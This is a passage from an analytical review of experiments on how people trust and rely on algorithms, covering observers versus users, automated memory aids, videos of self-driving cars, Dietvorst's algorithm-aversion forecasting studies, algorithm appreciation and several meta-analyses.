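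Practice could also explain some of the difference. According to the general description of the method, everyone practised alone for six minutes before the first trial, but in discussing the third experiment, the researchers write that only active users received hands-on training. If so, the passive users were also less familiar with the program, and might have depended less on their partners had they tried it themselves.

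The 2012 study seems to support the finding about passive users, but it may not be independent evidence, because Montague and colleagues list it among their project's publications and the third experiment used the same three conditions. They also summarise its result for active users differently, linking those users' trust to trust in their partner and to direct interaction with the technology, without mentioning computer anxiety. The claim about disposition is therefore less well supported than the claim about passive users.

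### Blaming the machine for a partner's trouble

A passive user who sees the target drift off centre can't feel whether the joystick is faulty or their partner is clumsy. In the first experiment, one passive user trusted everything except the joystick, because their partner had trouble controlling it.

This may explain another result from the third experiment. Passive users trusted the technology significantly less in the hard trial than in the normal one, while the researchers report no such drop for active users. The hard trial made the work more difficult without making the equipment less reliable. Active users could feel that the target was moving faster, but passive users may have seen their partner struggle and blamed the machine. However, in the first experiment the researchers directly tested whether the type of trial affected the two roles differently and found no significant effect.

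People may also judge a machine's user by the machine. In *Working with an invisible active user* (Xu and Montague, 2013), participants observed someone who did the tasks without being physically present, which is closer to pure observation than sitting side by side. The observers seemed to base their trust in the active user on their trust in the technology.

Patients face the same difficulty when they watch a doctor use a computer. *Trust in technology mediated collaborative health encounters* (2012) found that patients' trust in both their care provider and the technology was related to how they viewed the provider's use of it. A patient who sees a doctor fumble with a diagnostic program may wrongly lose confidence in the program or the doctor. The people who watched the flanker algorithms couldn't make this mistake because the algorithms had no operator.

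### What using an aid adds

People who use an aid learn both whether it was right and how they did themselves. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle separated these influences on trust with a memory task. Seventy-five people looked at 150 pictures, then did 40 trials in which they picked which of two pictures they had seen before. In each trial they chose without help, saw an automated aid's recommendation, and then made a final choice. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time for different groups. Participants could earn a bonus of $1 to $5 for good performance.

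After each trial, participants learned whether their final choice was right. Because there were only two pictures to choose from, they could also tell whether the aid had been right. They then rated their trust in the aid on a slider, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows the average change in trust from one trial to the next.

| First choice | Aid's recommendation | Final choice | Change in trust |
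|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

The other two combinations, in which people abandoned a choice that the aid agreed with, were too rare to analyse.

Trust changed more after failures than after successes, which isn't necessarily a bias when an aid is usually right. A correct recommendation raised trust more when it corrected a wrong first choice than when it confirmed a right one (p < 0.001). A wrong recommendation lowered trust more when the person had first chosen correctly, but this difference was marginally significant (p = 0.07).

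The final result also affected trust, but only when the aid was wrong. Trust fell by 5.0 points if a bad recommendation led someone to give up a right answer, and by 3.7 points if the person kept the right answer (p = 0.01). When the aid was right, people who ignored its advice and got the answer wrong gained about as much trust in it as people who followed the advice and got the answer right (p = 0.29).

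Yang and colleagues treat the difference of 1.3 points as outcome bias, in which people judge the same advice more harshly because it turned out badly for them. But they didn't assign people to follow or reject the advice. Someone who followed it probably trusted the aid more at that moment, so their trust could drop more. They may also have felt less sure of their first choice. An experiment could separate these explanations by choosing at random, on some trials, whether the aid's answer or the person's own counts.

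### Which influences an observer can have

An observer who sees the right answers gets most of the information that moved trust in this experiment.

| Influence on trust | Difference in points | Can an observer have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the aid was right | 4.9 to 5.8 | Yes, if the error is obvious or someone reveals the answer |
| Whether the person's own first choice was right | 0.7 to 0.8 | Only if the observer also forms an answer |
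| Whether the person's final choice was right, after bad advice | 1.3 | No |

A pure observer makes no final choice, so bad advice can't make them answer wrongly or lose a bonus. The passive users in the pairs, however, shared in the result, and in the first two experiments the best pairs won $20 per person. Someone who watches a stranger follow bad advice might react to the stranger's loss, but that differs from losing something themselves.

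Observers can form their own answer before seeing the algorithm's, although often they won't. In the flanker task they probably could, because the task was easy. A layperson who watches an AI assess moles may have no firm opinion for the AI to correct. If so, they would not gain the extra trust that comes from an algorithm being right where they were wrong.

An observer also has no performance of their own to defend. Yang and colleagues suggest that users' self-protection could explain why following good advice didn't raise their trust more than ignoring it did. People like to take credit for success, so users who got the right answer with the aid's help may have given it too little credit. If so, observers should give the aid more credit than users do after a success. The experiment didn't measure how people explained their results, so it can't confirm this explanation.

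Experiences that only users have seem to affect trust fairly little. An 80% accurate aid makes eight errors in 40 trials. Even if a user started with the right answer and followed the bad advice every time, losing an extra 1.3 points of trust per error would total only about ten points on the 100-point scale. Average trust at the end of the 40 trials was 57 for the 70% aid, 74 for the 80% aid and 82 for the 90% aid. The aid's record mattered more than what happened to the user on any one trial, which is a reason to expect well-informed observers to give ratings similar to users'.

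People who scored ten points higher on a survey of their general disposition to trust machines also ended up trusting the aid about 4.5 points more. This fits the claim that disposition influences active users, but the study had no observers for comparison, so it can't show that disposition influences users more than observers.

### Watching machines on video

In *Remotely Seeing Is Believing*, Jin, Xiao and Hyde (2025) tested people who only watched. They built a website they call a virtual laboratory, which plays a video to a group of people at the same time. Viewers clicked buttons to show how they felt and typed answers to questions in a chat the others could read.

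Eighty-three people attended a first session, and 75 completed a second one a week later. In the first session, two groups watched a 30-minute video of self-driving cars behaving well, and two watched an equally long video of them behaving badly, for example by turning into traffic. Before and after the video, everyone rated self-driving cars on 18 statements that avoided the word "trust".

Trust rose after viewers saw good driving and fell after they saw bad driving (p < 0.001 for each). In one of the two groups that saw good driving, the rise wasn't significant on its own (p = 0.131), partly because one viewer gave almost every item the lowest rating. Jin and colleagues conclude that watching such machines remotely can by itself change people's trust in them.

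The button clicks, which the researchers scored as positive or negative, show roughly how quickly this happened. People watching bad driving soon reported almost only negative feelings, while people watching good driving became more positive over the half hour. This resembles how users' trust changes more after a failure than after a success. But the researchers had edited the bad video to show one failure after another, so its viewers weren't reacting to occasional failures by a system that is usually right.

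In the second session, each group watched either power plants or robotic assembly lines working well. The groups began with similar trust in these machines, so a bad impression of the cars apparently hadn't carried over. Trust then rose in all four groups. People who had seen bad driving the week before ended up trusting the robots more than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.004), but there was no such difference for power plants (p = 0.745). The robots may have looked better in contrast to the bad cars, but only one of these two comparisons showed a difference, so the evidence is weak.

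The viewers also watched in groups. Jin and colleagues treated them as independent in the statistical tests, although one outspoken critic in the chat could have influenced a whole group. Montague and colleagues cite earlier work in which discussing a technology's trustworthiness made group members' opinions more extreme. Jin and colleagues suggest comparing shared viewing with solo viewing to measure the chat's effect.

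The study also had no group that used the machines. The researchers mention an earlier simulator experiment in which people sometimes took over from a self-driving car, and the car's bad driving could permanently damage their trust. The video study can't show whether observers forgive more easily than users, because nobody who saw the bad driving later watched the cars drive well.

### The comparison that is missing

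The pairs come closest to a fair comparison, because both partners saw the same equipment do the same things. But they were judging pumps, dials and a joystick, which made few decisions that anyone could trust or distrust. One passive user complained, "We have to do all the work for it." Passive users also helped with the planning and could ask their partner what was happening, which makes them more like co-workers than observers.

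Most other comparisons between observers and users involve different tasks. The flanker observers could see each error themselves and rated their trust after 160 decisions. Yang and colleagues' users needed feedback to know whether the aid was right, and rated their trust after every decision. Any difference in trust between these groups could be due to the difficulty of the task, the timing of the ratings or whether people used the algorithm or only watched it.

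A fair test would give observers and users the same sequence of algorithm decisions, with the same feedback and no chance to talk to each other, and then compare their trust ratings. We found no experiment that does this. Some forecasting experiments come closer by matching observers with other participants so that both see the same record, but they mainly test whose forecasts people will rely on.

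## Does watching an algorithm change whether people rely on it?

In the forecasting studies whose attention checks were mentioned earlier, Dietvorst and colleagues tested whether watching an algorithm changes whether people rely on it. Some participants saw an algorithm's forecasts beside the true results. All participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the algorithm's forecasts or a person's.

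### Fifteen forecasts and a bet

In Study 1, 361 people played the part of a business school admissions officer. They used application data, such as test scores and work experience, to forecast how successful real former students had been, as a percentile among their classmates. The researchers told them that "thoughtful analysts" had built a statistical model to make the same forecasts from the same data.

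One group, the observers, saw the model's forecasts for 15 students and each student's true percentile, but made no forecasts of their own at this stage. Other participants made 15 forecasts themselves and saw the true results, and some of them also saw the model's forecasts. A control group skipped this stage.

Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their pay for all of the next ten students. Each forecast within five percentiles of the truth earned $1. Afterwards, participants rated their confidence in the model and in themselves from 1 to 5, and estimated how often each came within five percentiles. The percentages of participants making each choice, given below, come from *An example data analysis*, which recalculates them from the original data.

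| Forecasts seen beforehand | Chose the model | Confidence in model | Confidence in self | Estimated share of model's forecasts within 5 percentiles | Estimated share of own forecasts within 5 percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 3.04 | 2.70 | 47% | 37% |
| Own only | 63% | 3.17 | 2.47 | 48% | 27% |
| Model's only | 26% | 2.49 | 2.60 | 28% | 33% |
| Both | 23% | 2.63 | 2.66 | 37% | 32% |

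About two-thirds of the people who had not seen the model's forecasts bet on it, compared with a quarter of those who had (p < 0.001). Seeing their own errors made no detectable difference to people's choices (p = 0.71). Yet the model would have earned participants more, an average of $1.78 compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts. Dietvorst and colleagues call this reluctance to use a better algorithm "algorithm aversion".

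### An inflated expectation comes down

People who bet on their own forecasts over the model's after watching it clearly made a mistake, but losing confidence in the model was not clearly one. The average bonuses imply that about 18% of the model's forecasts came within five percentiles of the actual result, compared with 14% of participants' own. The control group expected 47% of the model's forecasts to be that close, more than twice the true figure. People who had watched the model expected 28%, which was still too high but much closer.

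Simple counting would produce a drop of about that size. An observer who expected 47% of forecasts to be close would expect about seven in 15, but would typically see two or three. If the initial expectation had the weight of ten imagined forecasts, as in the earlier examples of the counting model, the estimate would fall to 29%. The forecasting model's average error of 23 percentiles was also unimpressive. Guessing the 50th percentile for every student would give an average error of about 25, assuming the students were spread evenly across the range.

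However, the observers had seen the model's errors but not their own, and they needed to know both to judge the bet. They still expected 33% of their own forecasts to be close, so betting on themselves made sense given their beliefs.

This can't explain everyone else's choices. People who had seen only their own errors expected the model's forecasts to be close 20 percentage points more often than their own. That gap was double the control group's, but they were no more likely to bet on the model. People who had seen both sets of forecasts also thought the model was somewhat more accurate, yet 77% of them bet on themselves.

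Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people learn more from an algorithm's mistakes than from a human's. The estimates only partly support this. After seeing the relevant forecasts, people lowered their estimate for the model by 18 points and their estimate for themselves by 10. Under the same counting assumptions, the estimates should have fallen by 17 and 14 points, with the larger fall for the model because people had overestimated it by more. By this rough measure, people lowered their estimate for the model by about the right amount and their estimate for themselves by slightly too little.

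Study 3b, the larger of the two online studies, gives a less favourable picture of what observers learn. Its participants predicted how US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. The control group expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, while people who had watched only the model expected 15. The true figure was six, so watching again made expectations more accurate. But participants also estimated the model's average error, which was a little over four ranks. The control group said 5.1, and people who had watched both the model and themselves said 6.5, so here watching made people more pessimistic and less accurate. They may have learned that exact answers were rare without noticing how close the wrong answers were.

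### Betting on the worse forecaster

In Study 1, 90 people saw both sets of forecasts, and 61 of them saw the model do better over the 15 students. Dietvorst and colleagues' test statistics and the recalculated counts together imply that 19 of those 61 then bet on the model. Only two of the other 29 did. The table shows the same calculation for the airline study, using counts from *Reproducing the original findings*.

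| Forecasts seen beforehand | Chose the model, student forecasts | Chose the model, airline forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| None, or own only | 64% | 57% |
| Model's only | 26% | 44% |
| Both | 23% | 42% |
| Both, and the model did better | 31% | 45% |
| Both, and the model did no better | 7% | 12% |

People were much more likely to choose the model if it had beaten them, so they did respond to the comparison. But even then, they were less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it forecast. That is hard to defend as learning, because seeing the model win should make it look like a better choice.

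The evidence any one person saw in Study 1 was fairly weak, so they could reasonably have remained unsure whether the model forecast better than they did. The model's average error was 3.5 percentiles smaller than the participant's, but this difference varied widely between people, with a standard deviation of 6.1. The evidence was much clearer in the airline task, where the model made about half as much error as participants did, and 90% of those who could compare the two saw the model do better. Watching still had an effect there, but it was smaller, at about 15 percentage points instead of 40.

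Choosing the wrong forecaster had a modest cost. In Study 1, people gave up an average of 40 cents out of a possible $10, or 22% of what the model would have earned. In the airline study, a single forecast could earn up to $1, and people who bet on themselves could expect to earn 30 cents instead of 49. These small stakes may have made it easier for people to act on a preference for their own forecasts.

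### Equal confidence, unequal bets

Across the five studies, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human bet on the human, especially if they had seen the model's forecasts. If trust ratings determined reliance, these people should have split roughly evenly. A majority chose the model only among people who were more confident in it than in the human.

Watching the model made people less likely to rely on it, even when they believed it was better than they were. In the airline study, some people thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect prediction. Among them, 63% of those who hadn't seen its forecasts bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had (p = 0.027).

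Study 2 shows that people can trust a model equally and still differ in whether they choose it. All 206 participants saw both the model's forecasts about students and their own, but Dietvorst and colleagues paid them in different ways. Some earned money for forecasts within 20 percentiles of the truth, some for forecasts within five, and the rest earned more the smaller their average error. People with the 20-percentile target were less likely to choose the model. Their confidence in it was about the same as everyone else's (2.84 against 2.73), but they had more confidence in themselves (3.20 against 2.67).

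These comparisons are complicated by the fact that participants rated their confidence after placing their bets and, in most of the studies, after making the paid forecasts too. Someone who had just bet against the model might lower their rating to justify the decision. This would make ratings and bets agree more closely, so it can't easily explain why so many people with equal ratings chose the human. But it weakens the researchers' statistical argument that watching reduced reliance by reducing confidence, since the choice may have influenced the rating. Some people with a slight preference might also have given equal ratings because the scale had only five points.

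### When the rival is a stranger

People may bet on themselves out of pride, or because they enjoy being paid for their own judgment. Study 4 removed these motives by having participants bet on either the model or another person's forecasts. Each of the 354 participants was paired with someone from Study 1 and saw the same forecasts and results as that person before betting. Of the five studies, this one is the closest to pure observation, because every participant judged both forecasters from the outside.

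Watching still reduced reliance. People who saw both forecasters were less likely to choose the model than people who hadn't seen it (p < 0.001). The reported test statistic implies a difference of roughly 22 to 24 percentage points, compared with 41 points in Study 1. Average confidence in the model was 3.30 in the control group and 2.86 among people who had watched only the model.

Participants in Study 4 were more likely to bet on the model than those in Study 1, which Dietvorst and colleagues take as a hint that people resist algorithms more when their own forecasts are at risk of being replaced. The confidence ratings strengthen this argument, because in every condition participants had less confidence in the model relative to the human in Study 4 than in Study 1. If those ratings had determined the bets, fewer people would have bet on the model in Study 4. But the two samples were recruited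 separately, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Comparing Studies 1 and 4 also suggests that competing with the model affected which forecasts people bet on more than how much confidence they lost in the model. In Study 1, people who forecast alongside the model rated their confidence in it 0.41 points lower than the control group did. In Study 4, people who saw the same two sets of forecasts without making any themselves rated their confidence 0.43 points lower than their own control group did.

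### Why a machine's errors might count for more

In every condition of the 2015 airline study, people thought the model was more likely than the human to make a perfect prediction. The data therefore don't support the explanation that people choose the human because they will accept worse forecasts on average for a better chance of a perfect one.

A later explanation is that people become less sensitive to additional error as errors grow. Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) proposed this, as Antoniou (2025) describes in the literature review of *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*. If the displeasure an error causes rises with its square root, a forecaster who always misses by 20 causes 4.5 units of displeasure each time. One who misses by 2 half the time and by 46 the other half causes an average of only 4.1, despite a larger average error of 24, so someone who felt this way would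 prefer the erratic forecaster. This could lead people to choose humans over steadier algorithms in uncertain tasks, but it fits the airline results poorly, since participants expected the model to do better both on average and at getting exact answers.

People may also think that a human will improve while an algorithm won't. In the 2015 studies, participants rated the human forecaster as better than the model at learning from mistakes and at getting better with practice. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found in seven preregistered studies that people avoid algorithmic advice partly because they assume algorithms can't learn from mistakes. Emphasising an algorithm's ability to learn reduced the aversion. But the human forecasters in Study 1 showed no improvement. Those who forecast alongside the model missed by an average of 27 percentiles during practice, and participants as a whole missed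 by 27 in the paid round.

### Taking advice from an algorithm nobody has watched

In the 2015 paper's control groups, people who had seen no forecasts usually chose the model. As Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation*, this suggests that people do not generally dislike algorithms, although many writers cite the 2015 paper as evidence that they do. The experiments in *Algorithm appreciation* examined how people respond to an algorithm before seeing how well it performs.

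In one of them, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice, and guessed again. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound below the true weight. For some participants the advice came from "an algorithm", and for others it was the average estimate of people in an earlier study. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm simply averaged those people's estimates. Logg and colleagues measured how far each person moved toward the advice:

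weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

Someone who changed their guess from 143 pounds to 153 would have moved halfway to the advice of 163, giving it a weight of 0.5. The average weight was 0.45 when the advice came from an algorithm and 0.30 when it came from people (p = 0.003). The researchers call this preference "algorithm appreciation". Both groups gave the advice too little weight. Moving halfway makes sense for advice from one random person, but this advice was the average of 415 people's estimates, so participants should have moved further.

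People also preferred algorithmic advice when they predicted the popularity of songs and how attractive one person would find another. Researchers who tried to predict the result of the attraction experiment expected people to favour human advice. The preference weakened when participants had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, a choice that most of the 2015 studies also required. Professionals who made forecasts regularly relied less on the algorithm than laypeople did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

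Algorithm appreciation and algorithm aversion are less contradictory than their names suggest. In the weight experiment, people could judge the algorithm only by its credibility, while in the forecasting experiments, reliance fell after people saw a record of errors. The two lines of research also measure different behaviour. A person can move partway toward advice without giving up control, but people in the 2015 studies had to bet entirely on the algorithm or not at all.

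### Ten chances to switch

If watching an algorithm fail turns people against it, the effect might last. A delegation experiment at the University of Mannheim in Germany, which Antoniou discusses, let people switch between a human and an algorithm as they saw more results. In each session, the participant with the best score on a test of financial knowledge and numeracy became the fund manager. The others, 102 in all, chose whether this person or an algorithm would invest for them. They chose ten times, each time for a block of six investments, and saw the decisions and results of both the manager and the algorithm.

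Each investment was a choice between a bond that paid €3 and a stock that paid €5 or €1. The stock was equally likely to be in a good state, with a 70% chance of paying €5, or a bad state, with a 30% chance, and its state stayed the same throughout a block. The algorithm used Bayes' rule to estimate the stock's state and picked the investment with the higher expected return. It still often picked the investment that turned out worse, because even a stock in the good state had a 30% chance of paying only €1.

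When the algorithm and the human managers charged the same fee, 56% of investors initially chose the algorithm. The share fell to 44% by the fourth and fifth blocks, then recovered to 63% in the last two. The algorithm earned an average of €0.58 more per block than the human managers, so the final shift was toward the option that earned more.

Investors reacted 20% to 60% more strongly, depending on the analysis, when the algorithm underperformed than when it outperformed, but this difference wasn't statistically significant. The researchers found no evidence that people were quicker to abandon the algorithm than the human after an error. The study had only about 100 investors, so it could have missed a modest effect of this kind.

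Because of the early dip, an experiment that stopped after four blocks would have shown reliance on the algorithm falling as people watched it, much as Study 1 did in 2015. Participants in Study 1 saw 15 forecasts and made one choice, so nobody knows whether they would have returned to the model after seeing 50 or 100. The experiments also differed in that the investors had simpler errors to judge and could not choose to invest for themselves.

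They were slow to recognise the better investor because they responded to luck rather than skill. The researchers divided each payoff into the expected return of the chosen investment, which reflected skill, and the difference between that return and the actual payment, which was luck. Luck in the previous block strongly influenced investors' next choice, while skill had no detectable effect. This is another form of outcome bias, which can affect observers whenever good decisions can turn out badly.

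Fees had a more immediate effect. When either the human or the algorithm cost €1 more per block, over 80% of investors chose the cheaper one. For most investors, a small, certain saving outweighed any preference between the two.

### Judging advice and taking it

In these experiments, people watched and then acted. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis, a statistical combination of many studies, of how people respond to advice from humans and AI. "Bystanders", who evaluated advice without acting on it, showed no significant preference on average between human and AI content. "Decision-makers", who had to accept or reject a recommendation, generally preferred the human's. For example, people rated AI-generated health plans as highly as human ones but were more likely to adopt a plan that a human recommended.

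Antoniou also found that people who only judged answers did not systematically favour those from humans. In a preregistered online experiment, participants decided whether five answers to economics questions were correct. Some learned that human economists had written the answers, and others that AI chatbots had. Participants did not have to act on any of the answers, so the result is weak evidence of whose advice they would have followed.

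Observation-only studies may therefore miss a preference for humans, because an observer who rates an AI as highly as a person may still prefer the person when a decision depends on it. However, the meta-analysis compares different studies, which may also differ in topic and in how much the outcome matters to participants. The preference for humans was weaker when a decision felt remote or had little personal relevance, so differences in stakes may explain some of the gap between judging and deciding.

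A separate meta-analysis, described in MIT's *How we really judge AI*, combined 163 studies to try to reconcile algorithm aversion with algorithm appreciation. People preferred AI when they thought it was more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment. Otherwise they preferred humans, by about half a standard deviation. The preference for AI was stronger in studies of attitudes than in studies of behaviour, which again suggests that favourable ratings overstate reliance.

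*Not all AI is created equal* (2025) pooled 440 results from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion to AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation. It concludes that resistance depends strongly on context, is changing rapidly, and often results from the way researchers study it. Only 67 of the 440 results measured behaviour, so the average mostly describes what people thought or said they would do. It also doesn't isolate the effect of seeing an algorithm's record, because it compares responses to AI with responses to humans, not people who have watched an algorithm with people who haven't.

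### Reliance can change while the record stays the same

*Interaction Context is Key* (2025) combined 89 results from 32 experiments on ways to make people more willing to use good algorithms. It found that these interventions reduced aversion to algorithms overall, with an effect size of 0.23.

One intervention lets people adjust the algorithm's answers. In three further studies of paid forecasting, participants chose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm built by experts. They were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and they performed better as a result. This was true even when they could make only very small changes, so people seem to have wanted some say in the result more than the power to correct large errors. People who only watch the algorithm have nothing to modify, so they would have no reason to mention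 wanting a say when asked to rate it.
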